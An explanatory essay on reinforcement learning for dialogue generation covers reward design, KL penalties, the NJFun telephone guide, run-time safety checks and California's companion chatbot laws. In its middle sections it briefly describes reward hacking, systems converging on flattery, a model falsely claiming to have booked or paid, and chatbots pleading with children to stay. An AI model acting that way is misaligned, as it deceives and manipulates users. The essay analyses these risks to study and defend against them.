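# Reinforcement learning for dialogue generation and what can be guaranteed about the result

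## How a conversation becomes a reinforcement learning problem, and what counts as a guarantee

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Task-oriented systems do a particular job, such as booking a restaurant table, while open-domain systems chat about anything. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Ni, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes both as a mapping from the user's message to a reply.

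In reinforcement learning, such a program produces replies, a person or another program scores them, and a training algorithm makes the higher-scoring replies more likely, without anyone specifying which words to use. Most people have encountered the method through chatbots. The training recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, ends with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats that recipe as canonical.

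The developer decides what earns a high score, but high scores in training don't guarantee how the system will behave with people the developer has never met. Promising that a chatbot will never ask for a password requires stronger evidence than rising scores during training.

### The conversation as a series of decisions

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, a model of repeated choice in which the results depend partly on chance. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) applies it to conversation. The state is the whole exchange through the user's latest message, and the action is the system's next reply. The user is the environment. After each reply, the user writes another message, with unknown probabilities, and the longer transcript becomes the new state. The policy is the trained system, treated as a rule that assigns a probability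 to each possible reply given the conversation so far.

The reward is the number that training tries to make large, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a conversation. Later rewards usually count for a little less, by a discount factor γ just below 1:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 received after the tenth reply adds about 0.63 to the return. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the conversations that the policy and its users might produce.

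Developers differ over when the reward should arrive. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) ends every conversation with the user's decision to accept or reject, and Jiang and colleagues likewise consider cases, such as a sale or a support request, where success is often visible only after the conversation ends. If a customer buys something after eight exchanges, the training algorithm receives one reward for eight replies and has to work out which of them helped. *SocialRL* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by scoring each utterance once it is complete, but it needs a scorer that can tell a good move from a bad one partway through the conversation.

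The state contains only text. In both *SocialRL* and *Unlocking Proactivity*, the other party has a goal or profile that the system cannot see, so two people who have typed the same words may react quite differently to the same reply. Developers also can't easily put real people inside the training loop. They often use a user simulator, a program (today usually a language model) that plays the human, but Jiang and colleagues point out that a faithful one is hard to build. Any claim about whole conversations that rests on simulated users is therefore primarily about the simulator and may not hold for real people.

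Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *ATPO* (2026), a method for medical dialogue, treats the complete reply as one large action and each token as a small action within it. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A reply of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only about 0.12. This is one reason nobody can describe a policy by listing its possible replies, as one could for a system with only a dozen.

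### Imitating people and earning reward

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns by imitation. Training adjusts it to give a higher probability to each next token in text that people wrote. In the recipe Lambert describes, developers first continue this training on well-written answers to questions, then train a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings or reactions), and finally apply reinforcement learning to the language model, using the reward model's output as the reward.

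Imitation trains a system to match the distribution of replies in its data, while reinforcement learning trains it to maximize expected reward. Suppose that a hundred human transcripts contain the same question, and that 60 continue with reply A and 40 with reply B. A perfect imitator gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, regardless of their quality. If raters score A at 0.50 and B at 0.51, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives B. Imitation reproduces the habits in the data, including bad ones, and Ni and colleagues report that dialogue systems which generate their own text tend towards dull replies. Training on reward can correct such habits, but it can also make a system always choose one reply over another that raters score almost as highly.

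Policy-gradient methods are the standard way to train on reward. They estimate how the expected return would change if each adjustable number in the model changed slightly, and then move all the numbers a small way in the direction of improvement. The estimate might seem to require a model of the user, but it does not. The probability of a conversation is a product of the user's probabilities and the policy's, and only the policy's depend on the numbers under adjustment, so the user's drop out of the calculation:

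gradient of expected return = average over conversations of [return × sum over replies of the gradient of log π(reply | state)]

The trainer lets the current policy π hold conversations, records each return, and raises the log-probability of the policy's replies in proportion to that return.

One gradient step can be worked by hand for a single state with two possible replies, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0. The model keeps a score for each, a and b, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: π(A) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). Both scores start at 0, so each reply has probability 0.5 and the expected reward is 0.5. The gradient for each score is the probability of its reply times how much that reply's reward exceeds the expected reward. For A that is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and for B it is 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.25 and −0.25,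 and the probability of A rises to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 0.62.

That calculation uses the rewards of both replies, but in practice the trainer sees only the reward of the reply the system gave. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) analyses this sampled version of the rule. If the system gives A, the step moves the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 and the probability of A to 0.73. If it gives B, the reward is 0 and nothing changes. On average, the scores move by the same amount as before, but each step depends on which reply is sampled.

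Mei and colleagues prove that in this one-state setting, the sampled rule converges with probability 1 to the action with the highest average reward, even if the step size never shrinks. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that no two actions have the same average reward. The guarantee concerns only reward, so if raters score flattery highest, the rule will converge to flattery.

Jiang and colleagues give a theorem for multi-turn conversations that has the same limitation. It compares a new policy with an old one, valuing each reply by the return expected if the old policy continued from there. If the new policy's replies are on average at least as valuable as the old policy's in every state, then the new policy's expected return is at least as high from any starting point. Nobody can test the condition in every state, since that means every possible transcript, and they note that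 both the reply values and the policy improvement are approximate in practice. Even if the condition holds, a rare harm can become more common while the expected return rises, if the reward does not register the harm or gains elsewhere outweigh it.

### The KL penalty

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show that when reward is the only objective, the best policy for a language model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among the texts that tie for highest. They call this distribution collapse and stress that a better reward would not fix it, since no one would want a system that could produce only one text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

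The usual remedy is an anchor. Developers keep a copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference model, and subtract from the reward a cost for moving away from it. The quantity to maximise becomes

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the reference model and β sets the weight of the cost. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies y that the policy gives. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to text of known quality, and it keeps it in the region that the reward model's training data covered, outside which a high score may be only an error that the policy has found. Scoring well by behaviour that the designers did not want has a name, reward hacking, and the KL penalty is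 a common defence against it.

For this objective the best policy has an exact formula. It gives each reply the probability

q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Substituting q into the objective and rearranging turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(π‖q). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence in the other is never negative and is zero only when π equals q, so q is the best policy and the only best one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result in much this way, and remarks that researchers on language models largely rediscovered a formula that control theorists had found in the 2000s. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches it by calculus, with a Lagrange multiplier to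 keep the probabilities summing to 1.

To see the effect of β, suppose that one reply has probability 0.01 under the reference model and earns reward 1, and that every other reply earns 0. At β = 1, the best policy gives that reply probability 0.01·e / (0.01·e + 0.99), or about 0.027, so training changes little. At β = 0.2, the factor e becomes e⁵, about 148, and the probability rises to about 0.60. At β = 0.1, it is above 0.99. The best policy at β = 0.2 stops at 0.60 because a higher probability would increase the penalty more than the expected reward. A policy that always gave the winning reply would have expected reward 1 and a penalty of 0.2 × log 100, about 0.92, for a net value of 0.08. The best policy has expected reward 0.60 and a penalty of about 0.42, for a net value of 0.18.

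The same formula applies to replies that a developer wants to eliminate. If the rare reply instead gets a reward of −1 and all others get 0, its probability at β = 0.2 falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 14,700, which is still about 68 in every million replies. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the general result that if the reference model gives every action a nonzero probability, so does the best policy under the penalty. With finite rewards, KL-penalised training can therefore make a reply rare but cannot rule it out, even when training works perfectly.

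The formula describes an ideal that no one computes, since Z is a sum over every possible text. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method) only approach it. The penalty is also asymmetric, because it heavily penalises replies that the reference model would hardly ever give but does not specifically penalise the policy for dropping replies that the reference model would have given. *ARMOR* (2026) attributes the loss of useful variety that it observed at ordinary settings of β to this asymmetry, and found that a very strong penalty, β = 1, pulled the model back towards its weaker starting point. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded small models simply for valid output, and the share of valid outputs approached 1 while their variety collapsed in all eight of the randomly chosen starting models. According to *BFS-PO* (2026),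 the reinforcement learning method GRPO includes the penalty, but a successor, DAPO, leaves it out.

### Property, specification, check and guarantee

A property is a statement about behaviour that is true or false of a system, such as "it never asks for a password". Testing it requires a specification, which is a version of the property precise enough for a person or a program to decide whether a given conversation satisfies it. "No reply contains the word *password* and a question mark" is a specification, but a poor one, because it forbids "Have you forgotten your password?" and allows "Tell me what you type to log in". A check is the procedure that applies the specification to a system or its conversations. A guarantee is a justified claim that the property holds, and it states its strength and assumptions.

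Korbak and colleagues give the example of a rule that a dialogue system should never produce a curse word. They define a function b that is 1 for acceptable texts and 0 for the rest, then multiply the reference model's distribution by b and rescale it to get the target distribution. Texts with a curse word then have probability zero, and all the others keep their relative probabilities. One version of the paper swaps the two values of b, so the formula as printed describes a system that produces only texts with curse words. The error is harmless in the paper because the surrounding prose makes the intention clear, but a training program would use the formula as written.

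The paper distinguishes between specifying the wrong target and failing to reach the right one, which are easily confused. More training helps only with the second. Ordinary software can also enforce the curse-word rule without training, by checking each reply at run time, discarding any that contains a listed word, and asking the model for another. This reduces the chance of a listed word getting through to zero, which finite rewards cannot do.

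Evidence that a specification holds comes in three strengths. The strongest is a proof for all inputs, which covers every message a user could send, including those designed to cause trouble. Such a proof is easy to give for the word filter because it involves only a few lines of code and not the neural network. The second is a statistical bound for a stated distribution of conversations. If a developer draws 1,000 conversations independently from that distribution and finds no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The bound does not cover a user who searches for the one message that breaks the system, or next year's users if their habits change. The weakest is a test result with no bound, such as a score on prompts that researchers chose by hand. Such a test can show that a failure exists, which is often the most useful thing to learn, but finding no failures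 does not give an estimate of the failure rate in use.

This ranking only compares evidence for the same specification. A proof that a system never uses any of 200 listed words may matter less to its users than an informal test of whether it gives dangerous medical advice.

The strength of the evidence depends largely on who or what can recognise a violation. A ban on certain words is a turn-level property, meaning that one reply is enough to judge it, and a program can decide every case. An invented fact is also visible in a single reply, but a program can check it only if the relevant facts are in a list. For example, a program can compare the address a system gives for a restaurant with the entry in the restaurant database, but for a remark about the causes of the First World War, developers use a judge. The judge is either a person or a judge model, which is a language model that decides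 whether a reply breaks the specification.

Detecting flattery also requires a judge, and a more discerning one, because whether a compliment is flattery or fair comment depends on the work it describes. Flattery is often a property of the whole conversation, as when the system drops a correct answer after the user objects. Any claim based on the judge's verdicts must account for its mistakes. If a judge model misses one violation in five and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.8% corresponds to a true rate of 1%. Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which people who compared texts for training agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

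Neither the program nor the judge can measure a user's growing dependence on a chatbot over several weeks. Each conversation may be harmless on its own, and the effects are largely outside the transcripts, in how the person sleeps, works and sees friends. Researchers have to follow the same people for weeks and compare them with others who used a different system or none, since someone who is becoming lonelier for other reasons might also chat more. Simulated users can't replace these people because they have no life outside the conversation for the system to affect. A reward given at the end of each reply, or even each conversation, comes too early to reflect the harm.

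### How small failure rates add up

Many tests score single replies, but users have whole conversations, and the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of turns. Suppose a system breaks some turn-level rule in 0.1% of its turns. If failures are independent, the chance of no failures in 100 turns is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, which leaves about a 9.5% chance of at least one. Over 1,000 turns, that chance rises to about 63%.

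Independence is a doubtful assumption in dialogue, where each reply depends on the earlier ones. The union bound doesn't require it, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of 100 turns has a 0.1% chance of failure, the chance that the conversation contains a failure is at most 10%. It can be as low as 0.1% if the failures all fall in the same few conversations. A developer who wants at most 1% of 100-turn conversations to contain a failure, and knows nothing about how failures cluster, therefore has to get the rate down to 0.01% a turn.

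The union bound still assumes that the 0.1% rate holds at every turn. At turn 80, it must hold over the conversations that actually get that far, where the state includes 79 of the system's own replies and whatever they have led the user to write. Tests on single opening messages measure the rate only at turn 1.

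## A telephone guide that chose from a fixed list of actions

Failure rates per turn are less of a worry when the developers have read every prompt the system can use, as they had with NJFun. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011, first published in 2002) describes this experimental telephone guide to leisure activities in New Jersey. Callers named an activity, a place and a time of day, and the system searched a database and read out the matches. People wrote the prompts in advance, and reinforcement learning chose between them only where dialogue designers disagreed about what was best.

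### What NJFun learned

NJFun learned to make two choices, both of which mattered because the speech recogniser, which turns the caller's voice into text, made errors. The first was who should lead the conversation. NJFun could open with "How may I help you?", which lets a caller give all three details at once but widens the range of sentences the recogniser must handle. Or it could ask for an activity by name and accept only activities as answers. The second choice was when to check the recogniser's output with the caller. In one call, the caller asked for a historic site in Stanhope and the transcript included the word "zoo". NJFun asked whether the caller wanted a zoo, the caller said no, and the system asked again. Checking can keep a recognition error from ruining a call, but it adds a turn even when the transcript is right.

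A few hundred calls can't cover every possible exchange, so Singh and colleagues reduced the state from the whole exchange to seven features, including which detail the system was asking about, the recogniser's confidence, and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. That left 62 possible states. The designers fixed the action in 20 of them and allowed two actions in each of the other 42. A policy therefore consisted of 42 two-way choices, which made 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, policies possible.

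For training, 54 AT&T employees phoned the system with six tasks, such as finding a winery near Lambertville that was open in the morning. They completed 311 calls. Whenever the system had a choice of actions, it picked one at random. The reward was 1 if the final database search matched the task exactly and −1 otherwise. Because the researchers had set the tasks, a program could compute the reward from the log without a rater or a reward model.

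From the logs, the researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each next state. Those frequencies are estimates of the user's probabilities, which policy-gradient methods do without. With them, a program can calculate the value of every action directly:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and the best action at every later step. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. Singh and colleagues set γ to 1, so later rewards counted in full. Suppose that asking for confirmation led to a state with value 0.5 in 30 of 40 calls and a state with value −0.2 in the other 10. The estimated value of asking is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.325. If moving on without confirmation always led to a state with value 0.1, the policy should confirm. The program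 repeats this calculation for all states until the values converge.

The resulting policy opened with "How may I help you?" and used narrower questions if it had to ask again. It confirmed mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low, but the confidence threshold for skipping confirmation differed for the activity, the place and the time.

Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to try the same six tasks with the learned policy. The completion rate was 64%, compared with 52% in training (p = 0.059). If learning had made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 6 times in 100. A score that gave partial credit for a search with some details missing also rose (p = 0.029). The callers' own ratings did not change significantly, so the evidence of improvement is limited to the reward and closely related measures.

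The change in completion also differed between early and late calls. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, although a fall of that size could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues suggest that the policy suited people who already knew the system, and that a service used mostly by newcomers might need retraining. This could apply to a guide to days out, since many callers may well use it only once.

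Random choices are also a weak standard of comparison. To compare the learned policy with five simple rules, the researchers looked for training calls in which the random choices happened to match each rule. The rule of always asking open questions and always confirming had an average reward of 0.27 over 11 such calls. The learned policy averaged 0.67 over the 12 calls that matched it, but the researchers had derived the policy from data that included those calls, which biases the figure upwards. With new callers it averaged 0.27. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the learned policy was better than that rule.

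### Rules that hold for every policy

Some claims about NJFun don't depend on these statistics. It never asked for the same detail more than twice, and it always reached the database search after at most 12 caller utterances. It also couldn't say goodbye before the conversation had begun, which Singh and colleagues mention because a system in an earlier simulation could.

These rules hold because the designers specify the set of allowed actions, A(s), for each state s. A policy can divide its probability among the actions in A(s) in any way, but every other action has probability zero. To enforce a rule that forbids an action in certain states, the designers need only leave that action out of A(s) for those states. The rule then holds for the random policy used in training, the learned policy, and any policy that a badly chosen reward might produce. Someone can verify the rule by reading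 a table of 62 states instead of examining 4.4 trillion policies.

NJFun's designers needed this property before training began. Their system made random choices while talking to real callers, so every possible sequence of choices had to make sense to them.

Williams in 2008, and the developers of Hybrid Code Networks in 2017, put hand-written limits of this kind on learned dialogue managers. If the manager is a neural network that gives every action some probability, software can apply the limit afterwards with a mask m(a, s), which is 1 for allowed actions and 0 for the rest:

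π_A(a | s) = m(a, s) · π(a | s) / Σ m(b, s) · π(b | s)

Suppose the network gives probability 0.7 to booking, 0.2 to asking for confirmation and 0.1 to repeating a question, and booking is not allowed yet. The mask sets the probability of booking to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.3, which gives about 0.67 and 0.33. Korbak and colleagues' curse-word rule uses the same operation, but the telephone guide has only a dozen actions, so a program can compute the sum exactly.

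Restricting the set of actions can lower the expected reward of the best available policy, and can't raise it. If the designers forbid an action that would have helped, the system can't learn to use it, however much it trains.

### Never book without confirmation

NJFun only looked things up, but a version that also made bookings would need a rule against booking without the caller's confirmation. This rule concerns the order of events, so the state has to record whether the caller has confirmed. Let c be a flag that starts at 0, becomes 1 only when the recogniser returns "yes" to a question about the current booking, and goes back to 0 if any detail changes. The designers would include booking in A(s) only when c is 1.

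The system can book only when c is 1. Since c starts at 0 and only a recorded "yes" can set it to 1, every booking follows a recorded "yes". Any later change to the details would have reset c, so the "yes" refers to the details actually booked. This proof assumes only that the code does what its designers intended, so it holds regardless of the reward, the training or the callers.

However, the proof applies to what the system recorded. NJFun's state stored the result of a confirmation question according to whether the recogniser returned "yes" or "no". If a caller says "no" and the recogniser returns "yes", the system makes a booking that the caller refused, while still satisfying the rule.

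Suppose the details are wrong in 10% of confirmation questions, and the recogniser turns 2% of the callers' "no" answers to those questions into "yes". Then 2 in every 1,000 confirmation questions end in a booking that the caller rejected. Asking twice would reduce this to 4 in 100,000 if the errors were independent, but a noisy line could easily cause both answers to be misheard. The designers' promise to the caller therefore depends on both a proof about the software and a measured error rate for the recogniser, and that rate may change with the callers and their phones.

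It is also unclear how much the rule would reduce the number of completed calls. In NJFun's training data, the best and the worst of the five simple rules both always confirmed. The best used open questions, while the worst used narrow ones and had an average reward of −0.6, though over only five calls.

### When the action can be any sentence

NJFun had ten ways of asking for a detail and three templates for confirming one, whereas a language model chooses from all possible strings of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, so nobody can write A(s) as a list of approved replies.

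Designers can still restrict the model to a list of acts, such as *ask*, *confirm* and *book*, and let it generate the wording. But the label no longer determines what the user reads. Under *confirm*, the model might write "Shall I book the table for seven?" or "Great, your table is booked for seven." The second sentence is false if no booking exists. The mask can block the booking, but it can't stop the model from falsely saying that a table is booked.

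The same difficulty affects the state. In NJFun, a recorded "yes" came from a grammar that accepted only yes or no. A user who types "I suppose so, unless there's somewhere cheaper" has given no clear answer, and if a language model classifies the reply as confirmation or not, its mistakes have the same effect as the speech recogniser's.

### Checks outside the model

Designers can still restrict what the surrounding software does. A language model pays a bill or books a table by writing a request in a fixed format, which ordinary code then carries out. That code can refuse any payment request unless a confirmation flag is set. If the model cannot set the flag, the proof for the booking rule applies again, regardless of what the model writes or how its developers trained it.

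If the flag records only that the user agreed to something, a user might approve a payment of $20 and the model might then request $200. The code should tie the flag to one amount and one recipient, and clear it after use. It should also display those details itself, because a summary written by the model could be wrong. A button marked "Pay $20 to the theatre" is less error-prone than a typed reply, although people do press buttons without reading them. These checks don't stop the model from falsely claiming to have paid, or from persuading the user to send money another way.

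A flag protects a single action, while *Safety as Computation* (Spera, 2026) applies the same approach to a network of dependencies. Its main aim is to save computation by reusing answers, but the calculation that makes reuse possible also serves as a safety check. The program starts with what the conversation has established, such as the area and price of a hotel. It then applies every rule whose conditions are met, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set, called the closure, contains everything the system can reach from its current state. If the closure contains a forbidden outcome, a gate blocks the next step.

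The check has to consider together everything the system has. In one of Spera's examples, search results, a hotel name and a day are not enough to make a booking, and neither are the number of guests and the length of stay, but the two sets together are. If booking is forbidden, checking each set separately would pass both and fail to detect that they allow a booking when combined.

Spera proves that the system will never take a forbidden step, under four assumptions:

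- The recorded state includes everything the system makes use of.
- Permissions and facts do not lapse during the conversation. If one does, the program has to recompute the closure.
- The list of forbidden outcomes is right.
- The rules match what the software can actually do.

Spera found no violations in 13,965 turns across 1,000 conversations from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about hotels, trains and similar services. But the test used the correct states that come with the collection instead of having a program work them out from the conversation, so the first assumption was true by construction. Spera presents the test as a check of the formal model and makes no claim about errors in tracking the state or about users who manipulate the language model. Spera also proposes a test that would delete up to 30% of the recorded details, and predicts that violations will stay below 1%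 of conversations if no more than 10% of the details are missing, but reports no result. Deleting details would not test the opposite error, in which the program records something the user never said, as with the misheard "no".

The forbidden outcomes in the test have names of the form "booked-without-confirmation". According to Spera, these are bookings made without a verified search for candidates, although the names suggest bookings made without the customer's consent. The rule for hotel bookings has five conditions (search results, name, day, number of guests and length of stay), and a "yes" from the customer is not one of them. The absence of violations is therefore no evidence that the customers had agreed.

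The fourth assumption depends partly on statistics, because an algorithm extracted the 34 rules from past conversations. It kept a rule if the result followed in at least 75% of cases. Spera shows that, given 100 cases, a rule whose true rate is below 60% has at most a 1.1% chance of passing. Across all 34 rules, the union bound puts the chance that at least one such rule passes at no more than about 38%. These bounds concern rules kept wrongly, which are the less dangerous mistake. If the algorithm leaves out a rule for something the software can do, the closure is too small, and the gate may miss a route to a forbidden outcome.

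### Timed notices for companion chatbots

A clock is a simpler run-time check, and California law already requires something similar. Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) describes as systems designed to meet social or emotional needs. It excludes chatbots used solely for customer service, so it wouldn't cover a modern NJFun.

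*Business and Professions Code section 22602*, as reproduced by Public.law, contains the main duties. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are interacting with AI. By default, it must also remind the user at least every three hours of continuing use to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Ordinary code can show both notices without involving the model, and a programmer can prove that the reminder will appear on time.

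As with the booking rule, the proof covers only what the software records. A fifteen-year-old who entered a false date of birth may get no notice, because the duty depends on what the operator knows. The programmer also has to decide when use is "continuing". If a five-minute pause resets the clock, someone who pauses every two hours could chat all day without a reminder. It is safer to keep counting through short pauses, since the law sets a maximum interval and allows more frequent notices.

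Other duties in the same section depend on language. The operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Code can reliably display a helpline number once the system detects that a user needs it. But people often express such thoughts indirectly, and a filter based on meaning will miss some cases. For known minors, the operator must also take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. That standard applies to the operator's efforts, and the section sets no acceptable failure rate.

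On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, which will change these rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and whose parents are suing OpenAI. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces the duties towards known minors, including the three-hour notice, with a longer list. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new requirements apply only from 1 July. Unless another provision delays the deletion of the old duties, no statute will require the three-hour notice or a replacement for it during the six months in between.

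Several of the new duties could be met with a timer or a setting. By default, children will be able to use a companion chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, with push notifications off, and only a parent can change these limits. Operators must determine users' ages by a method set out in law or give everyone the children's protections, which partly addresses the problem of false birth dates. Operators must still remind users periodically that the chatbot is AI, but the law no longer sets a three-hour interval.

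The same law requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is conscious, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context". A timer can guarantee that a notice suggesting a break appears on the screen, but it can't stop the model from following the notice with "Don't go yet, I'd miss you." The operator can enforce the one-hour limit by closing the session. Someone has to read the conversations, or use a judge model and measure its errors, to find out how often the chatbot pleads with a child to stay.

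## Two chatbots trained by talking to each other

NJFun's designers wrote every prompt, so they could make sure that each one moved the call forward. Designers of systems that generated their own replies could not ensure this. In the mid-2010s, such systems were known for giving dull answers and for soon getting stuck in a loop when two of them talked to each other. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Li, Monroe and colleagues tried to correct both faults by training a neural network on simulated conversations. Their work was an early use of deep reinforcement learning for open-ended chat, and they wrote the reward themselves as three formulas.

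### Dull replies and endless loops

The systems were sequence-to-sequence networks, which take in a message and generate a reply token by token, and they learned by imitation. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained one on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. For the message "What is your name?", its top-ranked reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.91 per token (a probability of about 0.40). "My name is Robert" scored much lower, at −1.55 (about 0.21).

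The phrase "I don't know" occurs in 0.45% of the sentences in that collection, and it fits almost any question. The probability of giving a name is split among Robert, John and every other name. A dull reply can therefore be the most probable one even if most film characters answer the question properly.

The 2015 paper proposed ranking replies by mutual information, which measures how much more probable a reply becomes once the message is known:

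score = log p(reply | message) − log p(reply)

Suppose that "I don't know" has probability 0.02 after this question and 0.01 after messages in general, while "My name is Robert" has probabilities 0.001 and 0.00001. The dull reply is 20 times as probable after the question, but it scores only log 2, or 0.69, while the name scores log 100, or 4.6.

This helped with dullness, but the loops remained. In one conversation from the 2016 paper, two copies of the mutual-information system reach "See you later" at the third turn and then keep repeating it to each other. In another, one says "I don't know what you are talking about", the other answers "You don't know what you are saying", and they repeat the pair. Each line is a plausible reply to the one before, so training a system to predict one reply at a time does not discourage the loop. A return summed over several turns can, because it includes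 the later turns where the repetition appears.

### Three hand-written rewards

The first reward is for ease of answering. Li and colleagues listed eight dull replies, including "I have no idea", and measured how likely each one was to come next:

ease = −(1/8) · Σ (1/N_s) · log p(s | a)

Here, a is the chatbot's reply, s is a dull reply from the list, N_s is the number of tokens in s, and p is the probability under the original imitation model. The reward is 0.69 if every token of the dull replies has probability 0.5, and 3.0 if every token has probability 0.05.

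The second is for new information:

novelty = −log cos(h_i, h_i+1)

The two h's are the lists of numbers the network uses to represent two consecutive turns by the same agent. The cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. Identical turns have a cosine of 1 and get a reward of 0. The reward rises to 0.11 at a cosine of 0.9 and to 1.20 at a cosine of 0.3.

The third is for coherence, and it is there to stop the other two from rewarding nonsense:

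coherence = (1/N_a) · log p(a | last two turns) + (1/N_q) · log p_back(q | a)

N_a and N_q are the lengths of the reply and of the turn it answers, q. The first term is high when the reply is probable given the conversation. The second comes from a separate model, trained on reversed pairs to predict the earlier turn from the reply. The question is easy to guess from "My name is Robert", but "I don't know" could answer almost any question. This is the mutual-information idea again, since by Bayes' theorem, penalising replies that are common everywhere amounts to giving some weight to this backward probability.

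The total reward for a reply is

0.25 · ease + 0.25 · novelty + 0.5 · coherence

The weights determine how much of one quality an agent can give up for a gain in another without lowering its total reward. Suppose an agent replaces a turn much like its last one (cosine 0.9) with a very different one (cosine 0.3). Novelty rises by log 3, about 1.10, which adds 0.27 to the total. A fall of 0.55 in coherence would cancel that gain. If only the forward term of coherence changes, a ten-token reply could be 243 times less probable given the conversation and still receive the same total reward. Li and colleagues found that the trained system sometimes moved to a less relevant topic, and they point to this trade-off between relevance and repetition.

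### From film subtitles to simulated conversations

Training had three stages. In the first, a network learned by imitation to predict each line of dialogue from the two before it, using about 80 million examples from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. The subtitles do not record who is speaking. Researchers treated each line as a new speaker's turn, although two neighbouring lines may belong to one character or to different scenes. The 2015 paper describes the collection as too unreliable for testing for this reason, and uses film scripts that name the speakers instead. So in the coherence reward, "probable given the conversation" means probable as the next line of a subtitle file.

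The second stage trained the network to produce replies with high mutual information, since a policy that mostly said "I don't know" would have had little variety to learn from. The network wrote a whole reply, and policy gradient adjusted its probabilities based on the reply's mutual-information score. A second network predicted that score, and the update used the difference between the actual and predicted scores, so a reply became more probable only if it scored higher than predicted. To keep training stable at the start, the researchers still used imitation to train the first part of each reply, then shortened that part until they were using the reward to train every token.

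The system held conversations only in the third stage. The program gave one agent a message from the subtitles, the agent replied, the other agent answered that reply, and so on. The state was the last two turns rather than the whole transcript. The three rewards applied to every turn, and policy gradient trained the system to increase their total over the dialogue. Simulations began at two turns and grew to at most five. With five candidate replies at each turn, one opening message can lead to 5⁵ = 3,125 different five-turn dialogues, and Li and colleagues say they stopped at five turns because of this growth.

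They also selected the opening messages, keeping the 0.8 million out of 10 million that were least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about". They did this to avoid openings such as "Why?", which give a partner little to respond to, although people who use a chatbot sometimes start that way.

The paper describes no KL penalty. The first half of the coherence reward partly substitutes for one, because it lowers the reward for replies that the imitation model would rarely give. But it does nothing to prevent the distribution collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe.

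### Longer conversations, similar replies

The automatic tests compared the trained system with the networks from the first two stages. To measure dialogue length, the researchers started simulated conversations from 1,000 messages and counted the turns until one agent gave a dull reply or largely repeated its own previous turn. They measured variety as the number of different words, or pairs of neighbouring words, divided by the total number of words generated. BLEU measures how much a reply overlaps with the line that followed in the data.

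| System | Turns | Different words | Different word pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 1.17 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 1.44 |
| Simulated dialogues | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 1.28 |

Conversations were about one turn longer after dialogue training than after the mutual-information stage, and replies varied more across messages. The replies also matched the actual next line less closely, which Li and colleagues did not mind because predicting that line was no longer the aim.

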